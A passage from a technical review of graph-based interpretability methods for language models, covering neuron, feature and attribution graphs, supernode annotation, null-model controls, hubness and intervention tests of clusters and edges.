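| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The graph still explained more than 60% of the variation when only the strongest 1% of edges remained. It also worked for models with up to 14 billion parameters. The advantage was smaller for other targets. With the small network and GPT-2, R² rose from 0.34 to 0.54 for the dates of artworks and from 0.57 to 0.65 for the locations of places.

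Zheng and colleagues conclude that the connections contain much richer information than the activations. This can't be literally true, because the correlations are calculated from the activations. A more likely explanation is that the baseline summarized each text too crudely. In the tests with dates and places, it used average activations. Suppose two coordinates average zero in each of two texts, but rise and fall together in one text and move in opposite directions in the other. Their averages would be identical, but their correlations could be 1 and −1. The graph also gives a GPT-2 probe 294,528 distinct correlations, compared with 768 averages. A fairer baseline would include other measures of how the activations vary within a text.

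The edges also depend on the coordinate system, which the transformer's architecture leaves largely arbitrary. For any text, rotating the space to that text's principal components makes every correlation zero. A model with suitably rotated weights could therefore produce the same output with no edges in its graph for that text.

Trained models nevertheless rely heavily on some coordinates. Zheng and colleagues set 1% of the coordinates in a middle layer to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In five Qwen2.5 models, removing the coordinates with the most connections reduced accuracy by 45 to 70%. Removing random coordinates reduced it by less than 1%, and removing those with the highest activations reduced it less than removing the most connected ones.

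This is causal evidence about the chosen coordinates, but not about the edges. Nearly 40 of the 50 most connected coordinates were the same in every text, so they may carry something the model always needs. To test an edge, researchers would have to change one of the two coordinates it connects and check whether the other changes.

### Graphs of learned features

Mapper, which joins overlapping groups, can also be applied to learned features instead of hidden states. Each node then contains features that point in similar directions. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* does this with a Mapper variant and features from GPT-2 small. It uses features on the grounds that raw weights or activations from language models offer limited insight, although they had worked for image classifiers. It reports no direct comparison, and the BERT graphs described earlier separated word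 senses without learned features.

One path in the GPT-2 graph runs from phrases such as "attributed to" and "associated with", through verbs such as "connect" and "belong", to phrases such as "according to" and "access to". The article interprets this as a progression toward more explicit kinds of relationship. A simpler possibility is that many of these features respond to the word "to" or to the words that usually come before it.

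The graph also depends on how similarity is defined. One of the article's contributors explains in a comment below it that the published graphs used correlations between features across a corpus, while the accompanying code compares the features' directions. The same contributor found a large group of features that responded to the previous token and whose automatic descriptions were mostly wrong.

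*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from lists of concepts instead of all the features. One list has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories. For each concept, the paper's tool searches the roughly 65,000 features in a layer of Gemma-2-2B for those with a similar written description, then builds a ball Mapper graph of the results. In one layer, a node with features for sugar, honey and bees connected the food and animal categories.

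The search depends on descriptions that a language model wrote, and their quality varies. A search for "fox" consistently returned features about Fox News. The ball size is also chosen partly for display, since the program shrinks the balls until no node has more than five features. A layer with tightly packed features therefore needs smaller balls, which makes it harder to compare the number of connections across layers.

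*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) builds a separate graph for each of 2,048 features from GPT-2 small. The nodes are the 30 tokens that appear most often near the feature's strong activations, and an edge joins two tokens that appear together there at least three times. The paper then compares the graphs' shapes and sorts the features into ten clusters.

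To evaluate the clusters, they labeled each feature by whether its tokens were mostly symbols, letters, numbers or a mixture, and calculated purity as the share of features with their cluster's most common label.

| Basis for clustering | Overall purity | Average purity of mostly alphabetic clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the token graph | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Direction of the feature | 0.754 | No such clusters |
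| Counts of tokens | 0.854 | 0.749 |

A simple count of tokens, with no graph, did best, although the test favored it because the labels came from the same lists of tokens. The graph's result is weak even without that comparison, because about three-quarters of the features were symbolic, so putting them all in one cluster would give a purity of about 0.754. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present the graph as a complement to token counts and point to the alphabetic cluster that feature directions alone did not reveal, but token counts also revealed alphabetic clusters, which were purer.

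### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how the model produced one output token for one prompt, which none of these feature graphs does. Ameisen and colleagues build theirs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the block. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones.

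The model with transcoder features in place of its feed-forward blocks is called the replacement model. For a given prompt, the graph has four types of node: the input tokens, the active features at each position, the possible output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The weight of an edge from node s to node t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the strength of the direct connection between them on this prompt.

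Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives 0.6 from a Texas feature, 0.7 from a feature for saying a capital, and −0.2 from a third, for a total input of 1.1. According to the graph, switching off the Texas feature would directly lower that input to 0.5. The incoming edges always add up to a feature's input because the method holds the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the original run, which makes all direct effects linear.

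A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the program removes nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default settings typically remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the explained behavior by a fifth. For one acronym prompt, the strictest setting left 27 nodes and the loosest left 236.

Researchers have to confirm a graph's explanation with a separate experiment. In the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, and Claude answered 98, the sum of 39 + 59, instead of 95. Reversing the features for the final 9 produced 91, although the same logic predicts 92, the sum of 36 + 56. The graph correctly identified features that affect the last digit, but it was not precise enough to predict the answer every time.

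### Supernodes

Even a pruned attribution graph usually contains several features with nearly the same role. Ameisen and colleagues' model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" to form the acronym NDAG. Three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the initial D mattered for the answer, so the researchers combined them into one supernode. Supernodes resemble clusters of hidden states, but their members only need to share a role in the prompt under study.

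Ameisen and colleagues grouped the features by hand. They tried clustering by feature direction and by connections, but neither covered all the groupings they needed. Annotating one graph in full can take a researcher one to two hours, and another researcher might choose different groups.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave the task to GPT-5 mini in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. The model describes each feature from example texts, sorts the descriptions into supernodes, then merges or removes groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. In 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the model found a supernode for the intermediate state or country. Strengthening these supernodes made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely.

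Patel and colleagues also compared automatic supernodes with human ones on 15 graphs. A language model read a description of a supernode and tried to pick which of ten features belonged to it. When the supernodes were of similar size, the model succeeded 81 to 83% of the time for automatic ones and 67% for human ones. The test favors automatic supernodes because they are built from the same kind of written description that the model reads. A person may group features by their connections, which the descriptions don't include. The automatic method ignores connections, layers and token positions, and Patel and colleagues found its labels too coarse for arithmetic.

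Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group nodes by what they do. Their nodes are neurons inside the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, they calculate which input tokens drive it and which output tokens it promotes or suppresses. The similarity of two neurons on a prompt is the harmonic mean of their input similarity, x, and output similarity, y:

similarity = 2xy / (x + y)

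Negative values of x and y count as zero. If two neurons respond to the same tokens (x = 0.9) but have different effects (y = 0.1), their similarity is only 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5.

This matters because neurons with opposite effects can partly cancel each other out when they share a supernode. With 16 clusters, 0.1% of the pairs within clusters had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for k-means and 14.6% for Ward's method. The silhouette score was only 0.07, though, so even these clusters were poorly separated. They may still be a useful way to divide the neurons.

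In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) test each feature on four or five extra prompts before naming it. One feature in the Dallas graph appeared to respond to the word "is". On the extra prompts, it also responded to "the" and "as", but only when the next word was "capital", so they labeled it a feature for saying "capital". Fixed rules then merge features with the same role and name into supernodes. In the Dallas graph, 458 of 1,182 features formed eight supernodes.

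They checked the supernodes by swapping one US state for another in Gemma-2-2B. They suppressed the features for one or more of the original city, state and capital, and strengthened the corresponding features for the new state. The model switched to the new capital in 72.8% of 2,450 swaps, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers and 4.2% for a set of the graph's most influential features with similar total influence. Disrupting the original answer did not test the labels, because random features suppressed it more than the labeled ones did in three of the four subjects they studied.

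The 72.8% success rate is a best case because the researchers searched for the combination of features and the strength that worked for each swap. The controls had a similar search, so the difference between the swaps and the controls is still meaningful. Many swaps also strengthened features for saying the new capital. Those features can succeed just by promoting the word, so their success is weaker evidence that the model first identifies the state. Success rates varied by subject, at 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters.

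Birardi and Paulo compared their automatic supernodes with manual ones, using Austin as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point. The automatic supernodes worked in 40 cases and the manual ones in 38. This difference is too small to rank the methods, but the results suggest that automatic supernodes can replace manual ones for this task.

### Contribution, succession and overlap

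An edge with a weight of 0.5 means something different in each type of graph:

| Graph | Meaning of a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Mapper graph, adjusted for node size | Half of the hidden states in the two nodes combined belong to both |
| Transition graph | Half of the moves from the first node lead to the second |
| Neuron graph | The two coordinates have a correlation of 0.5 while the model reads the text |
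| Attribution graph | On this prompt, the first feature adds 0.5 to the input of the second |

Unlike a transition edge, an attribution edge is a claim about the model's calculations, and it can be negative when one feature suppresses another. But an attribution graph covers only one prompt, while a transition graph can summarize thousands of texts.

In *GraphGhost*, Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) try to get both benefits by merging attribution graphs from many questions. They build each graph by tracing an answer back through the tokens of its written reasoning. Each node in the merged graph is a token at a particular layer. For example, the period at layer 22 contributed strongly in all four datasets shown for a small Qwen model.

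The method rescales the edge weights in each row to add up to 1. These weights represent shares of contribution, not how often one token follows another, even though they look like transition probabilities. Merging also brings back the problem with clusters, because all uses of a token at one layer share a node, whether a "2" is part of a multiplication or of a date. The method takes half an hour to three hours of GPU time per question.

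### The limits of the replacement model

The most serious weakness of an attribution graph is that its edges describe the replacement model rather than the original. With the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model, the replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so the two models would probably agree more often on ordinary text.

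To build a graph, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in as error nodes, so that the replacement's output for that prompt matches the original's exactly. Because this match is built in, it is not evidence that the two models work the same way. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there. When Claude refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

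Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the earlier token. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced Claude's answer, "B", to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which was active on the correct answer. The graph didn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention.

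Inactive features are missing from the graph, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Claude, for example, features for well-known people can suppress features for declining to answer. A graph of only the active features would not show why the model answered instead of declining.

Changing both models in the same way is a more direct test of whether they work alike. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences accumulated over later layers, so a long path through the graph is less reliable than a single edge. Within the original model, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature, which is high enough for the graph to help in choosing experiments.

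A cross-layer transcoder can also make the path in the graph shorter than the model's real path. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a seven-step chain through Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides the repeated strengthening that may take place in the model.

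Arora and colleagues use the model's own neurons as nodes instead of a learned replacement, so their graphs have no reconstruction errors. Their method still holds the attention weights fixed and treats other nonlinear steps as linear. Individual neurons also often respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features easier to interpret than neurons, so for now researchers have to choose between more interpretable nodes and nodes that belong to the original model.

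## How can structure in the model be told apart from an artefact of the method?

Clustering divides even random numbers into groups, so a graph of activations is evidence about a model only where it differs from the graph that the same method produces from data without the supposed structure. Such comparison data is called a null model. If a finding passes one of the tests below, the explanation listed beside that test becomes unlikely.

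| Test | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Repeat with new random seeds and new texts | The result came from one starting point or a few unusual texts |
| Vary the number of clusters, the threshold and the layer | The result appears only at one setting |
| Assign held-out data to the nodes | The nodes fit chance details of the data that formed them |
| Shuffle the order of visits | The edges show only how common each node is |
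| Apply the method to an untrained model | The architecture or the input produces the pattern without any learning |
| Apply the method to random vectors with the same mean and covariance | The overall shape of the cloud produces the pattern |
| Move hidden states between nodes, and compare with random changes of equal size | The pattern exists, but the model doesn't use it |

### Repeating the analysis

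Changing the seed and the texts separately shows where instability comes from. If the nodes change only with new texts, the corpus is too small or too varied. A new sample should contain different prompts, not just different tokens from the same prompts, because hidden states from one prompt resemble each other.

Held-out data need the same care. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) put 2,256 factual questions to four open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Rana computed a centroid for each answer, such as Argentina, by averaging the hidden states of the questions that received that answer. The test questions were about other people, towns and films, so no reworded copy of a test question contributed to a centroid.

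At the best layer of each model, 86 to 94% of the held-out hidden states were closest to the centroid of the answer the model then gave. The share was 6 to 8% with shuffled answers and 11 to 18% with vectors made from the spelling of the question, so neither chance nor clues in the wording can explain the match.

Changing the clustering algorithm can reveal more than changing its settings. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses k-means to sort the sentences of agents' reasoning into 12 clusters. HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that handles uneven density better, labeled 77.1% of the same sentence vectors as noise. Most of the k-means nodes may therefore be parts of a continuous distribution, and the paper refers to them by number instead of treating them as kinds of thought. It also compares the sentences in which an agent commits to an action with sentences at matching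 positions in the same decisions. Without that control, a cluster could seem linked to commitment only because it is common late in the text.

Shuffling the visits within each text preserves the text's length and how often each node is visited, but destroys the order of the visits. Suppose node B accounts for 40% of all visits. In shuffled texts, about 40% of the moves from any other node will lead to B, so an edge into B is evidence of order only if its weight is well above or below 0.4.

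### Untrained models and random vectors

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and proposes running each method on copies of the model with random weights. If B such copies each give a score, then

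p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies match the trained model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible value with 100 copies is about 0.01.

The paper applied this to linear probes that predicted the sentiment of movie reviews from BERT's activations. The trained model beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but it wasn't significantly better than the 100 random copies at any of them. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. Random layers preserve much of the information in the input, so a probe can beat guessing without relying on anything the model learned in training.

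The choice of which parts of the model to randomize affects what a comparison can show. To test whether Pythia-160M represents where places are, the paper kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained model's last layers explained significantly more. Keeping the trained embeddings also suits tests of concept clusters in BERT, because its embeddings already group many words by meaning. Comparison with a fully random model would show only that training matters somewhere, possibly just in the embeddings.

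Random vectors with the same mean μ and covariance C as the data provide a different check. To make one, researchers draw a list z of independent numbers from a bell curve and calculate

x = μ + Lz, where LLᵀ = C

Vectors drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real activations form an equally narrow cone and have the same principal components, but they contain no separate groups. If they produce the same graph property as the real vectors, the mean and covariance are enough to explain it. A difference is harder to interpret, because the Gaussian vectors also lack the extreme coordinates found in many models. Shuffling each coordinate separately across the real vectors keeps those extremes but removes the correlations between coordinates, so it is best to use both null models.

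### Hubs in many dimensions

In a graph that joins each vector to its nearest neighbors, a few nodes can collect a huge number of edges for purely geometric reasons, an effect called hubness. The usual measure is a vector's k-occurrence, the number of other vectors that have it among their k nearest neighbors. The average k-occurrence is always k. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) set k to 10 and call a vector a hub if its k-occurrence is at least 100.

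The main cause is that distances become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows. In a set of random vectors whose 300 coordinates each follow a standard bell curve, a typical vector lies √300 ≈ 17.3 from the mean, and a typical pair is √600 ≈ 24.5 apart. A vector that happens to lie only 15 from the mean is about √(300 + 225) ≈ 22.9 from the others. Because it is slightly closer than usual to almost every other vector, it appears in far more neighbor lists than a typical vector does. In three dimensions, distances vary so much that most vectors have neighbors much closer than any central point.

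Nielsen and colleagues found such hubs among real hidden states. They compared the last-layer vectors that five models produced for short passages, and the hubs were neighbors of passages with quite different meanings. A reader of the graph could easily mistake the hubs for central concepts.

Hubs also make the neighbor relation asymmetric. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) notes that if a vector is among the ten nearest neighbors of a hundred others, most of those cannot be among its own ten. One remedy is to connect two vectors only if each is among the other's k nearest neighbors, which limits every node to k edges.

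Some hubs do reflect what a model has learned. When Nielsen and colleagues ranked possible next tokens by the model's probabilities, the hubs were common tokens such as "the" and the comma. Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% otherwise. Researchers therefore need to check what the hubs are before removing them.

### A network of the vocabulary

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) combines several of these tests. The nodes in its graph are input embeddings instead of hidden states, so each token has the same vector in every context. The results therefore do not carry over to graphs of hidden states, although the same tests can be used on them.

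Hu built a network for each of six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters and vocabularies of 128,000 to 201,000 tokens. An edge joins two tokens if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. No threshold is correct in principle, so Hu tried values from 0.05 to 0.95 and worked just below the point where the average token has one neighbor.

The first apparent finding was that a few tokens had very many neighbors. The share of tokens with k neighbors fell roughly as k^−2.2, a pattern that also occurs in networks of words that appear together in text. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance produced a comparable pattern, as expected from hubness. They did so without any growth, so the pattern does not require the popular explanation that new nodes prefer to attach to well-connected ones. The hubs were also hardly concepts. In every model, at least 99 of the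 100 best-connected tokens contained no letter or digit, and they were mostly brackets, semicolons and quotation marks fused with line breaks.

The second finding did hold up. The trained embeddings form many small clusters, whereas the random vectors mostly join together. The table gives the size of the largest connected component in networks with the same number of edges.

| Tokens included | Trained embeddings | Same mean and covariance | Coordinates shuffled separately |
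|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 2–13% | 17–55% | 36–83% |
| Only tokens with a letter | 1.9–8.7% | 11–35% | Not tested |
| Variants of a word merged | 2.9–11.9% | 22–63% | Not tested |

The last two rows address whether the small clusters are just copies of the same word. Between 26% and 42% of the edges join tokens that differ only in capital letters or surrounding spaces, but the clusters remain when Hu merges these tokens. This shows that the embeddings are not a single Gaussian cloud, though the clusters may not be concepts, and Hu leaves open what they represent.

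Hu also tested whether consecutive tokens in a model's output tend to be neighbors in the network. Each model responded to nine prompts, and Hu compared the share of consecutive tokens that were neighbors with the share after shuffling each text's tokens 1,000 times. The share ranged from 0.07% in gpt-oss-20B to 9.1% in Qwen3-8B, and in five of the six models it was lower than in shuffled order. Qwen3-8B was slightly above its shuffled value of 8.4% because two of its texts repeated lists of movie titles. Drawing the text as a path over the network would have wrongly suggested that the models follow its edges, since the lines between successive tokens look like edges.

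Tokens from the same text were still about 400 to 4,900 times as likely to be neighbors as tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. Hu interprets this as evidence that each text occupies a small region of the network. But this baseline is too easy to beat, because most of the vocabulary never appears in an ordinary English text. Hu also notes that part of the effect comes from reusing the punctuation hubs. Pairs of tokens from two different texts would be a fairer comparison.

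Finally, Hu altered the embeddings of Qwen3-8B. Turning each one about 8 degrees away from its neighbors removed 92% of the edges, while turning each one equally far in a random direction removed 9%. On two prompts, the resulting texts did not differ noticeably in repetition or in how they covered the original network. This suggests, though from only two prompts, that the model does not depend on whether a pair of tokens falls just above or just below the threshold.

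### A class token at the root of a tree

*Neural Expectation-Maximization and Meta-Models* (Fu, 2026) draws a much larger conclusion from a graph. It interprets a transformer as a system for statistical inference. On this view, a hidden root cause produces a hierarchy of intermediate causes, which produce a hidden variable for each position, and each hidden variable produces a token. The transformer's layers gradually infer the hidden variables from the tokens.

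Fu looked for a hierarchy in the last-layer vectors of four models, using movie reviews and social media posts as input. Fu compared the vectors by cosine similarity and merged them into a tree with single linkage. Three of the models have a class token, whose vector represents the whole text. The words in phrases such as "cleaned up" merged early, and the class token joined last. Fu concludes that the models recognize the class token as the root cause.

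The order of merging is weak evidence that one vector is the root cause of the others, because single linkage always leaves the most isolated vector until last. Suppose the values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.8, 1.9 and 5.0. The first six join by a distance of 0.7, and 5.0 joins last, at 3.1, because it is an outlier, not because it caused the others. Fu's theory also doesn't clearly predict that a root cause would be an outlier, since a cause that influences every word might be expected to have something in common with all of them.

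A simpler explanation is that special tokens have unusual vectors. A class token doesn't represent a word and serves a different function from the tokens around it, so its vector may point in a different direction from any word's vector. The first token has an extreme vector in many GPT-style models, though nobody appears to have measured this for Fu's models.

Fu removed the other special tokens, such as the end-of-text marker, before building the trees. An easy test, which Fu does not report, would be to put them back. If the end marker also joined very late, joining late would be a sign of a special token, not of a root cause. A second test, also unreported, would be to replace the class token's vector with a random one. In hundreds of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to the other vectors, so it would probably join last too.

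### Moving hidden states between nodes

Even a stable cluster that no null model reproduces may play no part in the model's calculations. To find out, researchers can move a hidden state from one node to another and let the model continue. Rana did this with questions that the models had answered wrongly, using

h′ = h + (c_right − c_given)

where c_given is the centroid of the wrong answer and c_right that of the right one. Nine-tenths of the way through the network, the move produced the right answer in 83 to 97% of cases.

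Moving states the same distance in random directions changed the reply in 14 to 34% of cases but produced the right answer in only 2 to 4%. Without this control, the effect of any large disturbance could have been mistaken for evidence of structure. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the same control and explains that it works because a random direction in 2,048 dimensions is almost at right angles to the one under study. Rana also moved states toward the centroid of a third answer, and the models then gave that answer 82 to 95% of the time, so the effect depended on where the states were moved.

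A move so close to the output might simply write the answer into the hidden state. Rana's better evidence comes from the middle of the network, where the answer suddenly becomes readable at a single layer. Moves before that layer corrected at most 1% of the errors, while moves of about the same size soon after it corrected 4 to 16%.

These groups came from the models' answers. There is much less evidence for clusters found by unsupervised algorithms. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports only one cluster in which prediction and steering agreed, and that cluster consists of learned features. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) comes closer to what is needed, describing a way to push a middle-layer hidden state toward or away from the center of an unsupervised cluster while the model writes.

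Removing a concept is a weaker test than moving a hidden state, because removal can miss a real cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network in which two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Switching A off when the input is on changes nothing, because B keeps the output on. Switching A on when the input is off turns the output on. A researcher who only switched units off would wrongly conclude that A had no role.

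The boundary between two nodes can be tested as well. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved a hidden state in small steps from its value for one prompt, A, to its value for another, B:

A + α(B − A), with α going from 0 to 1

For prompts that differed in meaning, the output of trained models barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. In untrained models, it changed at a nearly even rate. The trained models therefore have boundaries of their own, although Gemma was an exception. Janiak and colleagues did not compare these boundaries with those of clusters. If the jumps between two k-means nodes usually came where the nodes meet, that would be good evidence that the division matters to the model's computation.

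### Testing an edge

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, built graphs from interventions. They ran GPT-2 small on sentences where it has to pick the right name, such as "Alice gave Bob a book. Bob thanked", and then on versions with the names changed. Like Meng and colleagues, they restored one hidden state at a time to its original value and measured how much the right name's score recovered. Each node in the graph is one layer at one position in the sentence.

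Most of the edges are still correlations. Two nodes have a strong edge if restoring each one helps in the same sentences, which could happen because both contain the same name. Testing whether an edge is causal requires changing both nodes together, and 120 nodes have 7,140 pairs, so the researchers tested only 50 of the most strongly correlated pairs and 50 random pairs. The first node's average influence on the second was 0.37 for the correlated pairs and 0.12 for the random ones. But restoring the first node as well as the second added no more to the final score for correlated pairs (0.02) than for random pairs (0.07). The edges seem to identify influence between hidden states, but not influence on the answer.

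The study's other controls are a good example for work on clusters. A classifier given the graph identified with 100% accuracy which of two changes the researchers had made to the names, but its accuracy fell to 50% when they shuffled the edges. A classifier given only the prompts also scored 100%, so the researchers balanced how often each name appeared. The prompt classifier then scored 55%, while the graph classifier still scored 100%. However, the graph was a compact summary of the interventions' effects, and a classifier given the unprocessed effects was just as accurate.

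*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) adds an edge to the graph only if it passes a causal test. The method starts with an attention head that attends to a particular token and removes the contributions of earlier components, largest first, until that attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become the edges. The paper also tests the descriptions that a language model writes for the edges. A description passes only if it fits the strongest examples significantly more often than random ones, and 63% passed in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The same test would work for cluster labels.

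The nodes in both of these graphs are parts of the model. For a transition graph, whose nodes are clusters, the natural test would be to swap hidden states between runs. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes the logic for small transformers. The test replaces the latest hidden state in one run with a hidden state from a second run. If the model then continues as it did in the second run, that state contains everything relevant. If it continues as it did in the first, the information lies in earlier tokens and the Markov assumption fails.

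If a graph's clusters reflect real structure in the model, swapping two hidden states from the same node should make little difference to which node comes next. Swapping states from different nodes should change the next node in the way the edges predict. Suppose 75% of moves from node A lead to B, but only 10% of moves from node C do. Moving hidden states from C to A should then raise the share that go to B from 10% toward 75%, while random changes of the same size should not. Minegishi and colleagues' reasoning graphs have not yet been tested this way.
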